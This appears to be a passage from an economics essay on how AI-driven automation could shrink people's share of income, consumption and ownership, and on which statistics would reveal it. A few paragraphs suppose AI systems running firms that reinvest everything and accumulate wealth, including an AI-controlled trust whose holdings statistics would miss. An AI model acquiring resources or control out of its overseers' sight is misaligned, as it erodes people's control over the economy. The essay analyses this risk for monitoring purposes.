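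Output grows fiftyfold while wages stay the same, so labour's share of income almost disappears. People might still do all the work in some fields, such as hospitality or live performance, but the cost of automating that work limits their pay.

Citadel Securities argues that firms will stop replacing people when computing becomes more expensive than labour, and calls this a natural boundary to automation. In Restrepo's model, the same cost comparison keeps wages above zero but doesn't protect labour's share of income, because the economy keeps adding computing much faster than it can add people.

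Restrepo also argues that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, which would be more than they had been adding to the AI economy. Total output would then rise, contradicting the assumption that competitive markets had already made it as large as possible.

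This argument applies to workers as a group, but people with a particular skill can still take a sudden pay cut when AI learns the last task that only they could do. The argument also depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. If data centre operators outbid residents of the AI-free zone for land and energy, those residents can't produce what they used to.

Restrepo accepts this exception but expects it to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo argues that even if it didn't, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would be little help to a family that rents its home and owns no land. Absolute disempowerment therefore remains possible if AI-run businesses outbid households for essentials, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

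Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, so the model leaves out who would pay for it and what they would want from it. But once almost all income goes to the owners of computing, how well people live depends mainly on how much computing they own.

### How fast people could lose ownership

Suppose people's wealth earns a return of r a year and they spend a fraction c of it, on top of whatever their wages and state payments cover. Their wealth then grows at a rate of r − c. If all the wealth in the economy grows at g, the share that people own changes at a rate of:

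r − c − g

In von Neumann's economy, the return on wealth equals the economy's growth rate, so people's share of total wealth shrinks at the rate they spend their wealth. If they spend 3% of it a year, their share halves in about 23 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 23).

This is only accurate once people own a small part of the economy. While they own most of it, their spending noticeably slows the growth of total wealth, so g is lower than r. If people own a share h and all other owners reinvest everything, total wealth grows at r − ch and people's share shrinks at a rate of c × (1 − h). If people started with 90%, they would own 82% after 23 years, about half after 73 years and 9% after 150 years. From then on, their share would halve roughly every 23 years.

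People's consumption is a fixed fraction of their wealth, so it grows at r − c, or g − c when r equals g. Their share of ownership can therefore shrink while they consume more every year. These invented cases assume that people spend 3% of their wealth and that prices don't change:

| Case | Return on people's wealth | Growth of all wealth | Yearly change in people's share | Yearly change in their consumption |
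|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 10% | 10% | −3% | +7% |
| Slow growth | 2% | 2% | −3% | −1% |
| People's investments lag behind | 6% | 10% | −7% | +3% |
| Other owners spend heavily | 7% | 3% | +1% | +4% |

People lose ownership equally fast in the first two cases. In the first, their consumption still doubles about every ten years, which is relative disempowerment. In the second, their consumption slowly falls, so they are heading towards absolute disempowerment. In the third case, people might have most of their wealth in homes while others own the fastest-growing companies. People's share can also rise, as it does in the last case.

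The same process could happen between groups of people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners collect untaxed income from an automated economy and reinvest it there, and their share of the country's capital climbs towards 70%. One countermeasure in the simulation is a public fund that buys shares on the population's behalf. Taxes could also help. In the simple formula, if people spend 3% of their wealth a year, a 3% annual tax on everyone else's wealth would make both grow at the same rate, so people's share would stop falling.

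### Whether investors must want to consume

The calculation depends on some owners continuing to reinvest while other people spend, and there is a serious argument that they will eventually stop. People invest so that they or their children can consume more later. A couple who save for retirement, for example, spend the money when they retire. On this view, a long investment boom in which consumption falls only postpones that consumption, and the machines will eventually make things for people.

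This argument is convincing if ordinary households own the machines. It also applies to companies that reinvest all their profits, because their shares rise in value and shareholders can sell some and spend the money. For growth to continue without human consumption, someone or something that doesn't want to consume would have to own or control much of the wealth.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* cites the sociologist Max Weber for the idea that people don't own capital only to consume. A billionaire, for example, may want a bigger company than a rival's and have no plans to spend the money, though the billionaire's heirs may eventually spend it.

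Institutions can last longer. A foundation whose rules let it spend only 1% of its assets a year would keep growing indefinitely if those assets earned 5%. Governments might also keep building automated factories and data centres for fear of falling behind a military rival, even if their citizens would prefer better hospitals.

AI systems could be the most persistent savers. An AI system that manages a company might have the goal of making it grow, with no instruction to pay anything out. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which AI systems own some of the physical capital. Both people and AI systems accumulate capital in this economy, as long as the AI systems respect human property rights.

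These owners can be rare at first. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything, while everyone else spends 3% of their wealth a year and all wealth earns the same return. Their share would grow to half of the total in about 150 years. So even if most owners want to consume, wealth gradually moves to those who don't. However, the savers would have to avoid heavy taxes, bad investments and changes in the law throughout that time.

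People could also remain the legal owners and still lose out. Suppose they own every share in a group of automated companies, and the AI systems in charge reinvest all the profits in more machines. Any one shareholder can sell some shares to buy food, but if all of them try, there is no extra food to buy, because the companies have been producing steel and robots. To consume more, the shareholders would have to make the companies produce consumer goods instead, by voting for different managers, demanding dividends or persuading a government to tax the profits.

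## Separate accounts for AI output and the problem of real growth

Most of the growth examples so far have kept prices constant, but statisticians have to deal with prices that change. They divide spending by a price index, called a deflator, to find how much quantities grew, which economists call real growth. If spending on bread rises 5% and the price of bread rises 3%, people have bought about 2% more bread. This calculation is much harder for AI, because this year's models can do things that last year's couldn't do at any price.

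Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that in 2024 and 2025, US AI output grew by about 145% a year in nominal terms and about 2,600% a year in real terms.

### The AI island

Ordinary statistics divide AI output among cloud computing, software publishing, data processing and professional services. Korinek and McKelvey measure it as a whole by imagining that every American data centre and AI laboratory stands on one island. The island imports electricity and human labour, and exports AI services. If it were a country, its GDP would be the value of its final products minus its imports. They call this figure AI GDP.

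Some of the island's output stays there, because developers use AI tools in their own research and train new models. This counts as investment in "model capital". Chips and data centres come from the rest of the economy, so buying them raises the island's investment and imports by the same amount and leaves AI GDP unchanged. The huge sums companies spend on data centres therefore affect AI GDP only later, when the chips produce computing.

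### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey calculate AI GDP in money terms from the electricity that data centres use:

1. They take projections of AI data centres' electricity use and divide by the power that each type of chip needs, which gives the number of hours the chips worked.
2. They multiply those hours by the price of renting each type of chip for an hour.
3. They assume that half of the computing trains and develops models and the other half runs finished models for users, which is called inference.
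4. They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, because customers also pay for the model and the software around it.
5. They add training and AI services together, then subtract electricity and labour.

In an invented example, a data centre uses 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in an hour, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. That makes 10,000 chip-hours, worth $20,000 at a rent of $2 each. Half of the chip-hours go to training, which is valued at their rent of $10,000, and the other half produce AI services worth $15,000, for a total of $25,000. Subtracting $1,120 for electricity and $1,030 for labour leaves $22,850 as the data centre's contribution to AI GDP.

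These are the results for the United States, in billions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 45 | 110 |
| AI services | 28 | 68 | 164 |
| Electricity | −2 | −6 | −12 |
| Labour | −2 | −5 | −11 |
| AI GDP | 42 | 102 | 251 |

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)*, US GDP was $27.8 trillion in 2023, $29.3 trillion in 2024 and $30.8 trillion in 2025. AI GDP was therefore equal to 0.15%, 0.35% and 0.8% of US GDP in those years. The $148 billion rise in AI GDP in 2025 was about a tenth as large as the rise in nominal US GDP.

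These percentages compare sizes and don't show how much smaller US GDP would be without AI. Korinek and McKelvey value all computing at its rental price, including the computing behind free chatbots. Most AI services are also intermediate consumption, which US GDP leaves out.

The equal split between training and inference is an assumption, based on anecdotal accounts because developers publish so little. Changing it hardly affects nominal AI GDP, which in 2025 would be about $268 billion if inference took 70% of the computing and about $233 billion if it took 30%. The margins on AI services and the cost of the engineers who run them are also rough assumptions. The electricity data are better supported, because a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales roughly agrees with them after Korinek and McKelvey adjust for the difference in coverage.

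### Why real growth is so much faster

To turn spending on inference into quantities, Korinek and McKelvey needed a price for AI of constant quality. They used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models, and tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance. The price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year, so each dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as the year before. But models' answers to test questions became about 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers as the year before (35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16), and the price of an answer fell by 94% a year.

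Spending on inference also grew to about 2.4 times its previous level each year. Multiplying that by 16 gives 39 times as much output, or growth of about 3,800%.

Training output grew more slowly. Each year, the amount of physical computing roughly tripled and developers needed about two-thirds less of it to reach a given level of performance, which together multiplied training output by almost nine. Combining training with AI services and subtracting the island's imports gives real AI GDP growth of about 2,600% a year.

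With 2023 set to 100, real AI GDP was 2,700 in 2024 and 74,445 in 2025. At 2023 prices, the 2025 output would have been worth $31 trillion, slightly more than all of US GDP that year. Customers would have bought far less at those prices. They bought as much as they did because answers that cost $1,000 in 2023 cost about $4 in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey compare this to a country whose exports grow so fast that their price collapses. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called an extreme form of this "immiserizing growth". Similarly, the computer chip industry's share of GDP stayed modest for decades while what its chips could do grew enormously. When prices fall this fast, buyers get much of the benefit, but they may be companies rather than people.

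Official price indices show nothing like a 94% fall. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the series for software other than games rose from 100 in June 2006 to 111.6 in April 2026. If statisticians used that index for AI services, real growth would be close to the 145% growth in spending. Even in fast-moving industries such as computer chips, official price falls of 20% to 30% a year are unusual.

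Software prices already affect the headline figures. In November 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of real growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. It raised nominal growth from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the revision to real growth came from lower estimates of inflation. According to Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices.

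### Better models and more valuable models

The 2,600% figure depends on treating better test scores as more output. Statisticians already do something similar for computers and cars with hedonic adjustment, which estimates what a product with fixed characteristics would cost. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that this method adjusts for the quality of what companies supply, not for how much buyers value it. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails gains little when a new version can prove theorems.

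Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement. They are right, but the estimate depends heavily on the deflator. If the price of AI services had fallen by 50% a year instead of 94%, the output of those services would have grown by about 390% a year, roughly a tenth of the estimate.

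Korinek and McKelvey give only an upper bound on how much improvements in AI services could have added to real US GDP growth. It assumes that all the improvement passed directly into the final goods and services that people and companies buy, which they don't claim happened. Under that assumption, growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how such a small sector could have such a large effect. In 2023, AI GDP was equal to 0.15% of US GDP, so 2,600% growth adds 3.9 percentage points to US GDP growth at 2023 prices. At the much lower prices of 2024, the same increase adds only 0.3 points. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a Fisher index, which takes a geometric average of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones. The result here is about 2 points.

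An official version of AI GDP is probably years away. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) consider a satellite account, a set of statistics for an activity that spans several industries, in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, where all three work, already has one for the marine economy. But the tables behind such accounts have no category for AI alone. The government doesn't collect AI prices either, so statisticians would need private data or companies' financial reports. Highfill and colleagues also leave open whether to include data centre construction, which the island method treats as an import. Including it could make the total much larger.

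Korinek and McKelvey want governments to start keeping separate accounts for AI output now because the effect on GDP could arrive suddenly. Better chips and free websites made workers more productive or gave people something to do with their time, so the number of people and the hours they had limited the gains. AI may replace workers instead. Once it can do a job, employers will compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model, so AI prices might stop falling. The growth in AI's capacity would then start to appear in GDP, and a government that relied on taxing wages would have had little warning.

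### AI GDP and control

AI GDP provides one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues proposed, AI's share of GDP. Like the indices based on AI investment and electricity use, it measures the amount of AI rather than how much AI decides. If more companies let AI agents choose suppliers, AI GDP might hardly change, because choosing a supplier can take very little computing.

AI GDP also doesn't show who benefits. Most of what remains after subtracting labour and electricity costs is income for the owners of chips, data centres and models. AI GDP in money terms could be the same whether human shareholders spend that income on houses and holidays or automated companies reinvest all of it.

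The $251 billion is also a gross figure, and much of it has to go toward replacing old chips before people can spend the rest on themselves.

The division between the island and the "human economy" would become misleading as other industries automated. If a steelworks with no staff buys route planning from a data centre, Korinek and McKelvey's method counts the purchase as an export to the human economy. AI GDP would record the island's sales in the same way even if nearly all its customers became automated firms.

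AI GDP shows how quickly the AI sector is growing relative to the rest of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey don't present it as a measure of control, but they regard the gap between AI growth and ordinary GDP growth as a useful signal. The gap could close as AI makes people better off, or persist because the gains never reach them.

### Food and string quartets

Even perfect price data would not make real GDP a reliable guide to how well people are doing. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP has no fixed relation to prosperity across the different paths technology could take. Trammell thinks that if we compared two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

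The argument starts from how statisticians combine growth in different goods. Leaving out investment for simplicity, they weight each good by its share of spending:

Real growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity grows by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to real growth. This weighting works well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same way however rich they are, which economists call common, homothetic preferences. But a billionaire spends a much smaller share of their budget on food than someone close to starving.

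Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances, once it is more than negligible, grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and now they have music too. But as food becomes more plentiful, an extra apple matters less to them, and a growing part of their spending goes on quartets:

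| Quartets' share of spending | Measured real growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 75% | 2% |
| Almost 100% | about 1% |

A welcome invention has reduced measured growth from 5% to about 1%. Real GDP also depends on the path an economy takes. Suppose quartets average half of all spending for 20 years, so real GDP grows by 3% a year and ends up 1.8 times as large, instead of 2.7 times as large without them. If all the musicians then retire, people have the same food as people in an economy that never had quartets, but their real GDP is at least a third lower.

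Statisticians can correct some problems with new goods, for example by using GDP-B surveys to value free products. Trammell's problem would remain, because it comes from the weighting and not from missing data.

A good reason to be sceptical is that countries with higher real GDP are usually more prosperous, and most countries have become more prosperous as their GDP has grown. Trammell agrees, but replies that we can't learn about possible futures from these comparisons. Suppose researchers could raise the output of a single good by 5% a year, or of two goods by 2.5% each, or of five by 1% each. An economy with five goods could be a much better place to live than one with a single good, even though its measured growth would be a fifth as fast. Yet within the five-good economy, GDP and prosperity would still rise together, and richer countries would be able to buy more of everything.

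### Slow growth after full automation

An earlier post by Trammell, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), applies the argument to an economy with two goods, one old and one new, where machines do all the work. People value each additional unit of the old good less, but they value every unit of the new good equally. After automation, productivity in both grows by 30% a year for 14 years. Productivity then starts doubling every year for the old good and stops growing for the new one. By then, people spend 66 times as much on the new good as on the old one, so doubling the old good's output adds only 1.5% to GDP (100% ÷ 67). Without the new good, measured growth would be 100%.

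In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel argues that this is basically Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-growing industries to take up a growing share of spending. Riedel attributes the slowdown to people's preferences rather than to automation or new goods, and expects rapid GDP growth as long as some people have unlimited demand for things such as giant computers or space travel. Trammell considers the two ideas closely related but thinks Baumol's version concerns existing goods. New goods could keep growth slow even if the output of everything we buy today increased enormously. The choice between these descriptions matters little for measurement, because under both, real GDP growth can slow while machines' capacity grows rapidly.

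Trammell doesn't think slow growth is the natural central case after full automation. If each robot can build A robots a year and people save a fraction s of output, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so Trammell sees no obvious reason why A should be small. But limited goods such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and human company could take up most spending and hold GDP back. Trammell's personal judgement is that there are about even odds that real growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, with a very wide range for the peak growth rate.

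### Real growth during human exclusion

Trammell's examples show that people can become much better off while GDP barely grows. GDP can also grow quickly while people become worse off, because the same weighting is based on spending, regardless of who does it. In the final year of the earlier ten-year example, households did less than a third of the spending, so even a sharp fall in their consumption would have had a limited effect on growth.

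Here is an invented economy in which households account for 30% of spending and companies' purchases of machines for the other 70%. In one year, the quantity of goods and services that households buy falls by 2%, and spending on machines rises by 10% in money terms. Real growth depends on what statisticians decide has happened to the price of machines:

| Measured change in machine prices | Growth in the quantity of machines | Real GDP growth |
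|---|---|---|
| Down 15% | 29% | about 20% |
| Up 6% | 4% | about 2% |
| Up 9% | 1% | about 0% |

Households lose the same amount in all three cases, but GDP booms in one, grows at an ordinary rate in another and stalls in the third. The price of machines might actually differ between the cases, or statisticians might disagree about how much the same machines have improved. A gap of 24 percentage points between estimates of the same price is plausible, because the official software index and Korinek and McKelvey's index for AI services differ by more than 90 points a year.

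## Which published statistics would show human exclusion

GDP could keep growing while people were excluded, but other official statistics would probably show at least part of the exclusion. Five are worth checking, starting with what people consume and ending with what a country has left of its output after replacing worn-out equipment and paying foreign owners.

| Statistic | Latest US figure | Delay after the quarter | Possible warning sign |
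|---|---|---|---|
| Real household consumption per person | Growing at more than 3% a year | 1 month | Falls by 2% over two years while GDP grows |
| Household consumption share | About 68% of GDP | 1 month | Falls below 58% |
| Labour share | About 53% of business output | 5 weeks | Falls by more than 1 point a year while total real pay also falls |
| Household ownership of companies | About four-fifths of shares | 10 weeks | Falls by 2 points in five years without more foreign buying |
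| Net national income | About five-sixths of GDP | 2 months | Falls per person while GDP per person rises |

The warning levels in the table are judgements, based mostly on how much the American figures have moved in the past. No official body sets such levels. All five statistics concern what people receive, not who decides how resources are used, so a country could pass every check even if AI systems alone chose which new factories to build.

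### What people consume

Real household consumption per person is household spending, adjusted for changes in consumer prices and divided by the population. It comes first because a fall in consumption while GDP grows is the clearest sign of absolute disempowerment. Consumption also falls in recessions, as it did in 2009, but then GDP falls too. In the earlier ten-year example, where GDP doubled while households consumed a tenth less, consumption would have fallen 2% by the end of the second year.

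An average can rise while most people gain nothing. The highest-income fifth of American households does roughly 40% of the spending. If those households spent 10.5% more and everyone else spent the same, total consumption would grow by 4.2%, equal to its annual growth rate in the third quarter of 2026.

Median consumption, the amount that half of households exceed, would show human exclusion, but the United States has no official quarterly figure for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes average spending for each income group from a yearly survey, usually at least nine months after the year ends. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) also produces distributional accounts, which divide total personal income among households and give a median. These are also yearly, and they measure income, which can differ a lot from what a household consumes. A typical family's consumption could therefore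 fall for more than a year before official data showed it.

### The two shares

Household consumption has risen from about 59% of GDP in the late 1960s to about 68% now. A share below 58% would be lower than in any year since the Second World War. In the ten-year example, the share falls below 58% in the fourth year, when GDP is up 17% and household consumption is down only 4%.

A high share doesn't guarantee that people are doing well. American statisticians count health care as household consumption even when a government programme such as Medicare pays for it, and health care accounts for much of the share's long rise. If hospitals raised their prices, the share could go up without anyone getting better treatment.

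On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, the labour share fell 1.6% in the latest year, or nearly 0.9 percentage points, about twice its average yearly fall since 2000. But in Restrepo's model, the labour share can almost disappear while total wages stay the same, so an analyst should also check whether real pay is falling. The labour share also includes chief executives' salaries and AI researchers' bonuses, so it can make most people's pay look better than it is.

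The two shares could move in opposite directions because people also pay for what they consume with dividends, pensions, state benefits, savings and loans. As the labour share falls, their consumption depends more on what they own and on what governments give them.

### Who owns the companies

Household ownership of company wealth is the fraction of companies' value that belongs to people, directly or through funds and pensions. The Federal Reserve's quarterly Financial Accounts show who holds American shares. Households hold roughly two-fifths directly, and other American holders, mainly funds and pension schemes, hold about the same amount. Foreign investors hold just under a fifth, up from less than a tenth in 1990. Most foreign-held shares ultimately belong to people or governments in other countries, so that increase isn't in itself a sign of human exclusion.

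These accounts could miss human exclusion because of how the Federal Reserve calculates households' shareholdings. It starts with all shares and subtracts those it knows other investors own, so the household total includes any shares it cannot trace, including those held by many American hedge funds. If an AI system controlled a trust that reinvested everything and filed no separate data, the trust's shares could appear as household wealth.

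The fall could also be too slow to notice. In the earlier calculation, where people spent 3% of their wealth a year and other owners reinvested everything, people's share of the economy's wealth dropped from 90% to 82% over 23 years. Ordinary revisions to the statistics could easily hide a fall of about a third of a percentage point a year.

Share ownership is also very unequal. The Federal Reserve's separate figures by wealth group show that the richest 10% of households own nearly 90% of household-held shares, and the poorer half own about 1%. If wages disappeared, dividends would support very few families unless governments redistributed them.

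### Net national income

Net national income is GDP plus the income residents earn abroad, minus the income foreigners earn in the country and minus the wear on buildings, machines and software. This wear equals about a sixth of American GDP, up from about an eighth in 1960, partly because computers and software don't last as long as buildings.

This makes the figure useful during an AI boom, but it depends on how long statisticians assume the equipment will last. Suppose companies own $1 trillion of AI chips. If statisticians assume the chips last six years, the chips lose about $167 billion of value a year. If they assume three years, the loss is about $333 billion. That assumption alone would change net national income by roughly 0.5% of GDP, with the same chips and the same output.

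### The United States in the third quarter of 2026

BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% and its estimate of household consumption growth from 3.8% to 4.2%, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The US population is growing by no more than about 0.5% a year, so consumption per person grew at an annual rate of more than 3.5%.

Household consumption makes up about 68% of GDP and contributed roughly 2.9 of the 4.3 percentage points of GDP growth. Rio Times reports that household consumption grew by 3.4% in the second quarter, when GDP grew by 2.2%. Consumption therefore grew faster than GDP over the two quarters, which is the opposite of what human exclusion would cause.

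This happened during a surge in AI investment. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8%, the fastest since 2020, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The surge didn't push down the household share, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and imported equipment adds nothing to GDP. Imports took 2.58 percentage points off growth.

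Some of the investment was an increase in stocks of unsold goods rather than spending on equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists this increase, mostly at wholesalers and manufacturers, among the main reasons investment rose. Companies may run these stocks down again within months.

The figures on who was consuming are less reassuring. The Standard reports that richer households contributed most to the growth in spending because the stock market had made them wealthier. Share prices then fell sharply in the autumn. Wages had at times risen more slowly than prices, and many households were saving less and drawing on their savings.

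A family that sells shares to pay for groceries keeps up its consumption but owns less of the economy. Households as a group own as much as before if another family buys the shares, but if the buyer is a company buying back its own shares, or an investor who never spends, consumption can stay high for years while human ownership shrinks. A low saving rate is therefore a reason to look closely at the ownership figures.

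Companies also took a large part of the growth in income. Profits from current production rose by $206 billion in the quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the previous one, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. US GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, so growth at an annual rate of 6.2% in money terms adds about $480 billion to its yearly total in one quarter. The rise in profits was about two-fifths of that. The comparison is rough because profits include earnings from abroad, but it fits with a falling labour share.

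The monthly data were weaker than the quarterly data. On the day of the first GDP estimate, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) noted that consumption was flat in the latest month and that personal income excluding government transfers had fallen. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) puts real consumption growth at 0.1% in September and zero in October. Real after-tax income fell by 0.2% in September and rose by 0.5% in October. The saving rate was 4.1% in October, up slightly after two monthly falls.

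Together, these data are good evidence that Americans as a group weren't suffering absolute disempowerment in 2026. They are compatible with relative disempowerment, since the labour share was close to its lowest level on record, but they can't show that AI was responsible. They also can't show whether the typical family was consuming more. The survey that could help with this won't be published until well into 2027.

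### How much one quarter can show

BEA estimates each quarter's growth three times in about three months, and may change the result again in later years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) page lists the recent estimates:

| Quarter | Original estimate | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
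| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | due 23 December |

The estimate moved by at least half a percentage point in each of these quarters. In September, BEA raised its figure for the first quarter of 2026 again, to 2.5%. A one-point gap between GDP growth and consumption growth is therefore no cause for alarm if it lasts only a quarter, but one that lasts two years and remains after revisions is much harder to dismiss.

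Consumer prices rose just as unevenly, at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter and 2.1% in the third, so an analyst who looked at wages in only one of those quarters could misjudge what they would buy. The 3.8% rise in consumer prices over the twelve months to October is a fairer figure to compare with wages.

### Ireland's modified income

Ireland already publishes a statistic that estimates how much of its GDP belongs to its residents. The Central Statistics Office created modified gross national income, or GNI*, in response to the 26% jump in GDP in 2015, and has published it since 2017.

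Ordinary gross national income starts with GDP, subtracts what foreigners earn in the country and adds what residents earn abroad. GNI* also subtracts:

- wear on intellectual property that multinationals have moved to Ireland
- wear on aircraft that leasing companies own there
- the profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland but belong mostly to foreign shareholders

Suppose a multinational moves patents to Ireland, and they bring in €10 billion a year without employing anyone there. The patents lose €4 billion in value each year, and the other €6 billion is profit for the foreign parent. GDP rises by €10 billion. Gross national income rises by only €4 billion, because the profit belongs to foreigners, and GNI* doesn't rise. In recent years, GNI* has been a little under 60% of Irish GDP.

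GNI* is a good precedent because it shows that statisticians can publish a new headline figure within about two years of discovering that the old one is misleading. But it only separates residents from foreigners, so it can still count income that no person receives. For example, if the patents belonged to an automated Irish company that reinvested all its profits, the €6 billion would stay in GNI*.

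An equivalent figure for human exclusion would have to subtract profits that no person can realistically claim. That would be much harder to calculate, because a shareholder in a company that reinvests everything can usually still sell the shares.

### China, oil exporters and war economies

China's household consumption share fell from about 47% of GDP in 2000 to about 35% in 2010, and is still only around 40%. A warning based on the share alone would have gone off early and stayed on for more than twenty years. Yet households' real consumption roughly doubled between 2000 and 2010, because GDP was growing by about 10% a year. Much of China's investment also went into homes, railways and power stations that people use.

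The Chinese case is partly a real alarm, though. Local governments, state-owned companies and state banks directed much of the investment, partly with household savings that earned very little interest. People consumed more but had limited influence over where a huge share of the country's resources went. That resembles relative disempowerment, except that officials, not AI, made the decisions.

Oil exporters are a closer comparison in one respect, because an oil industry can produce a lot with few workers. During Equatorial Guinea's oil boom, GDP per person gave almost no idea of how most people lived. It was around $20,000 at the boom's height in 2008, although about three-quarters of the population had been living in poverty in 2006. The government could collect revenue from oil companies and depended little on its citizens' work or spending.

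Norway also has a lot of oil and a low household consumption share, but its people are among the richest in the world. The state takes a large part of the oil income, saves it in a public investment fund and spends some of the returns on public services. Ownership and taxes explain much of the difference between the two countries, so the consumption share is hard to interpret without knowing both.

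During the Second World War, household consumption fell as a share of US GDP, from about 69% in 1940 to 48% in 1944. Real GDP grew by about three-quarters in those four years, while official figures show household consumption rising by about a tenth. Some economic historians doubt even that rise, because rationing and price controls hid shortages that would normally have raised prices.

An analyst who looked only at GDP and consumption in 1944 might have suspected human exclusion. Checking the labour share would have corrected the mistake, because war factories employed and paid millions of workers. The extra output went to weapons bought by the government, not to investment by automated companies. Household consumption was also back above 60% of GDP by 1946. A fall in that share caused by AI would be more worrying if wages also fell and no one could name an event that would end the decline.

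### Benefits that people don't pay for

Free services could make a falling consumption share harmless. GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a measure from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is meant to capture their value. It estimates consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a single sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50. With 115 million users, the yearly benefit is:

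$124.50 × 115 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026. The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in those months came from more users.

These benefits are large, but American households spend roughly $22 trillion a year, so $183 billion is only about 0.8% of their consumption. If household consumption fell by a tenth, as in the ten-year example, the benefit would have to be about twelve times as large to make up for it. It would have to be larger still to make up for the surplus people would lose on the food, travel and clothes they gave up.

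The benefit is very unevenly distributed. The median user would have accepted $11.48 to give up chatbots for a month. About 12% refused even $500, and because Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped valuations at $500, those people account for about $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × 500). If every user had the median valuation, the total for March would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The true total could also be higher than $172 billion, since some people might have refused $1,000 too.

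There is some evidence that free digital services reduce inequality. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), Avinash Collis points out that rich and poor people get the same search engine, and says that lower-income people seem to gain more from digital goods relative to their income. The chatbot survey is broadly consistent with this, because users' income was only weakly related to how much they valued the tools.

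The offers in the survey were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money and a month without AI are at stake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any such bias to be similar in each survey, which would make the growth in the figures more reliable than their level.

A rise in GDP-B could even be a sign of lost control. Someone who has forgotten how to write a report without AI would demand more money to give it up, and so would someone whose employer now expects twice as many reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, other things being equal, people who used AI for work valued it at $9.10 a month more than other users. Part of that difference could be dependence, which the survey question can't separate from enjoyment or usefulness. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises the related problem that AI systems can become very good at satisfying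 wants they helped to create.

The Stanford researchers' method also works least well for the goods that matter most in absolute disempowerment. Collis says people struggle to put a price on things they need to survive, and may not know whether to answer $1 million or $10 million. He suggests measuring changes from one year to the next instead. GDP-B could therefore measure the value of a better chatbot quite precisely, but the loss of affordable food or heating only roughly.

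Ruan proposes judging an economy by people's lasting ability to live well, with some minimum conditions that no gain elsewhere can offset. The theory has no estimates yet, but the minimum conditions are useful for interpreting the statistics. If a poor family's consumption of food and energy falls below what it needs, analysts should treat that as a warning, regardless of how much value the family gets from a free chatbot.

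## What market prices would and would not show

Official figures can take a year or more to show what a typical family consumes. Market prices change daily, and some depend on what investors expect to happen decades from now, so prices might in theory provide an earlier warning of human exclusion. But a price only shows how much buyers will pay for something, not who they are or how badly they need it.

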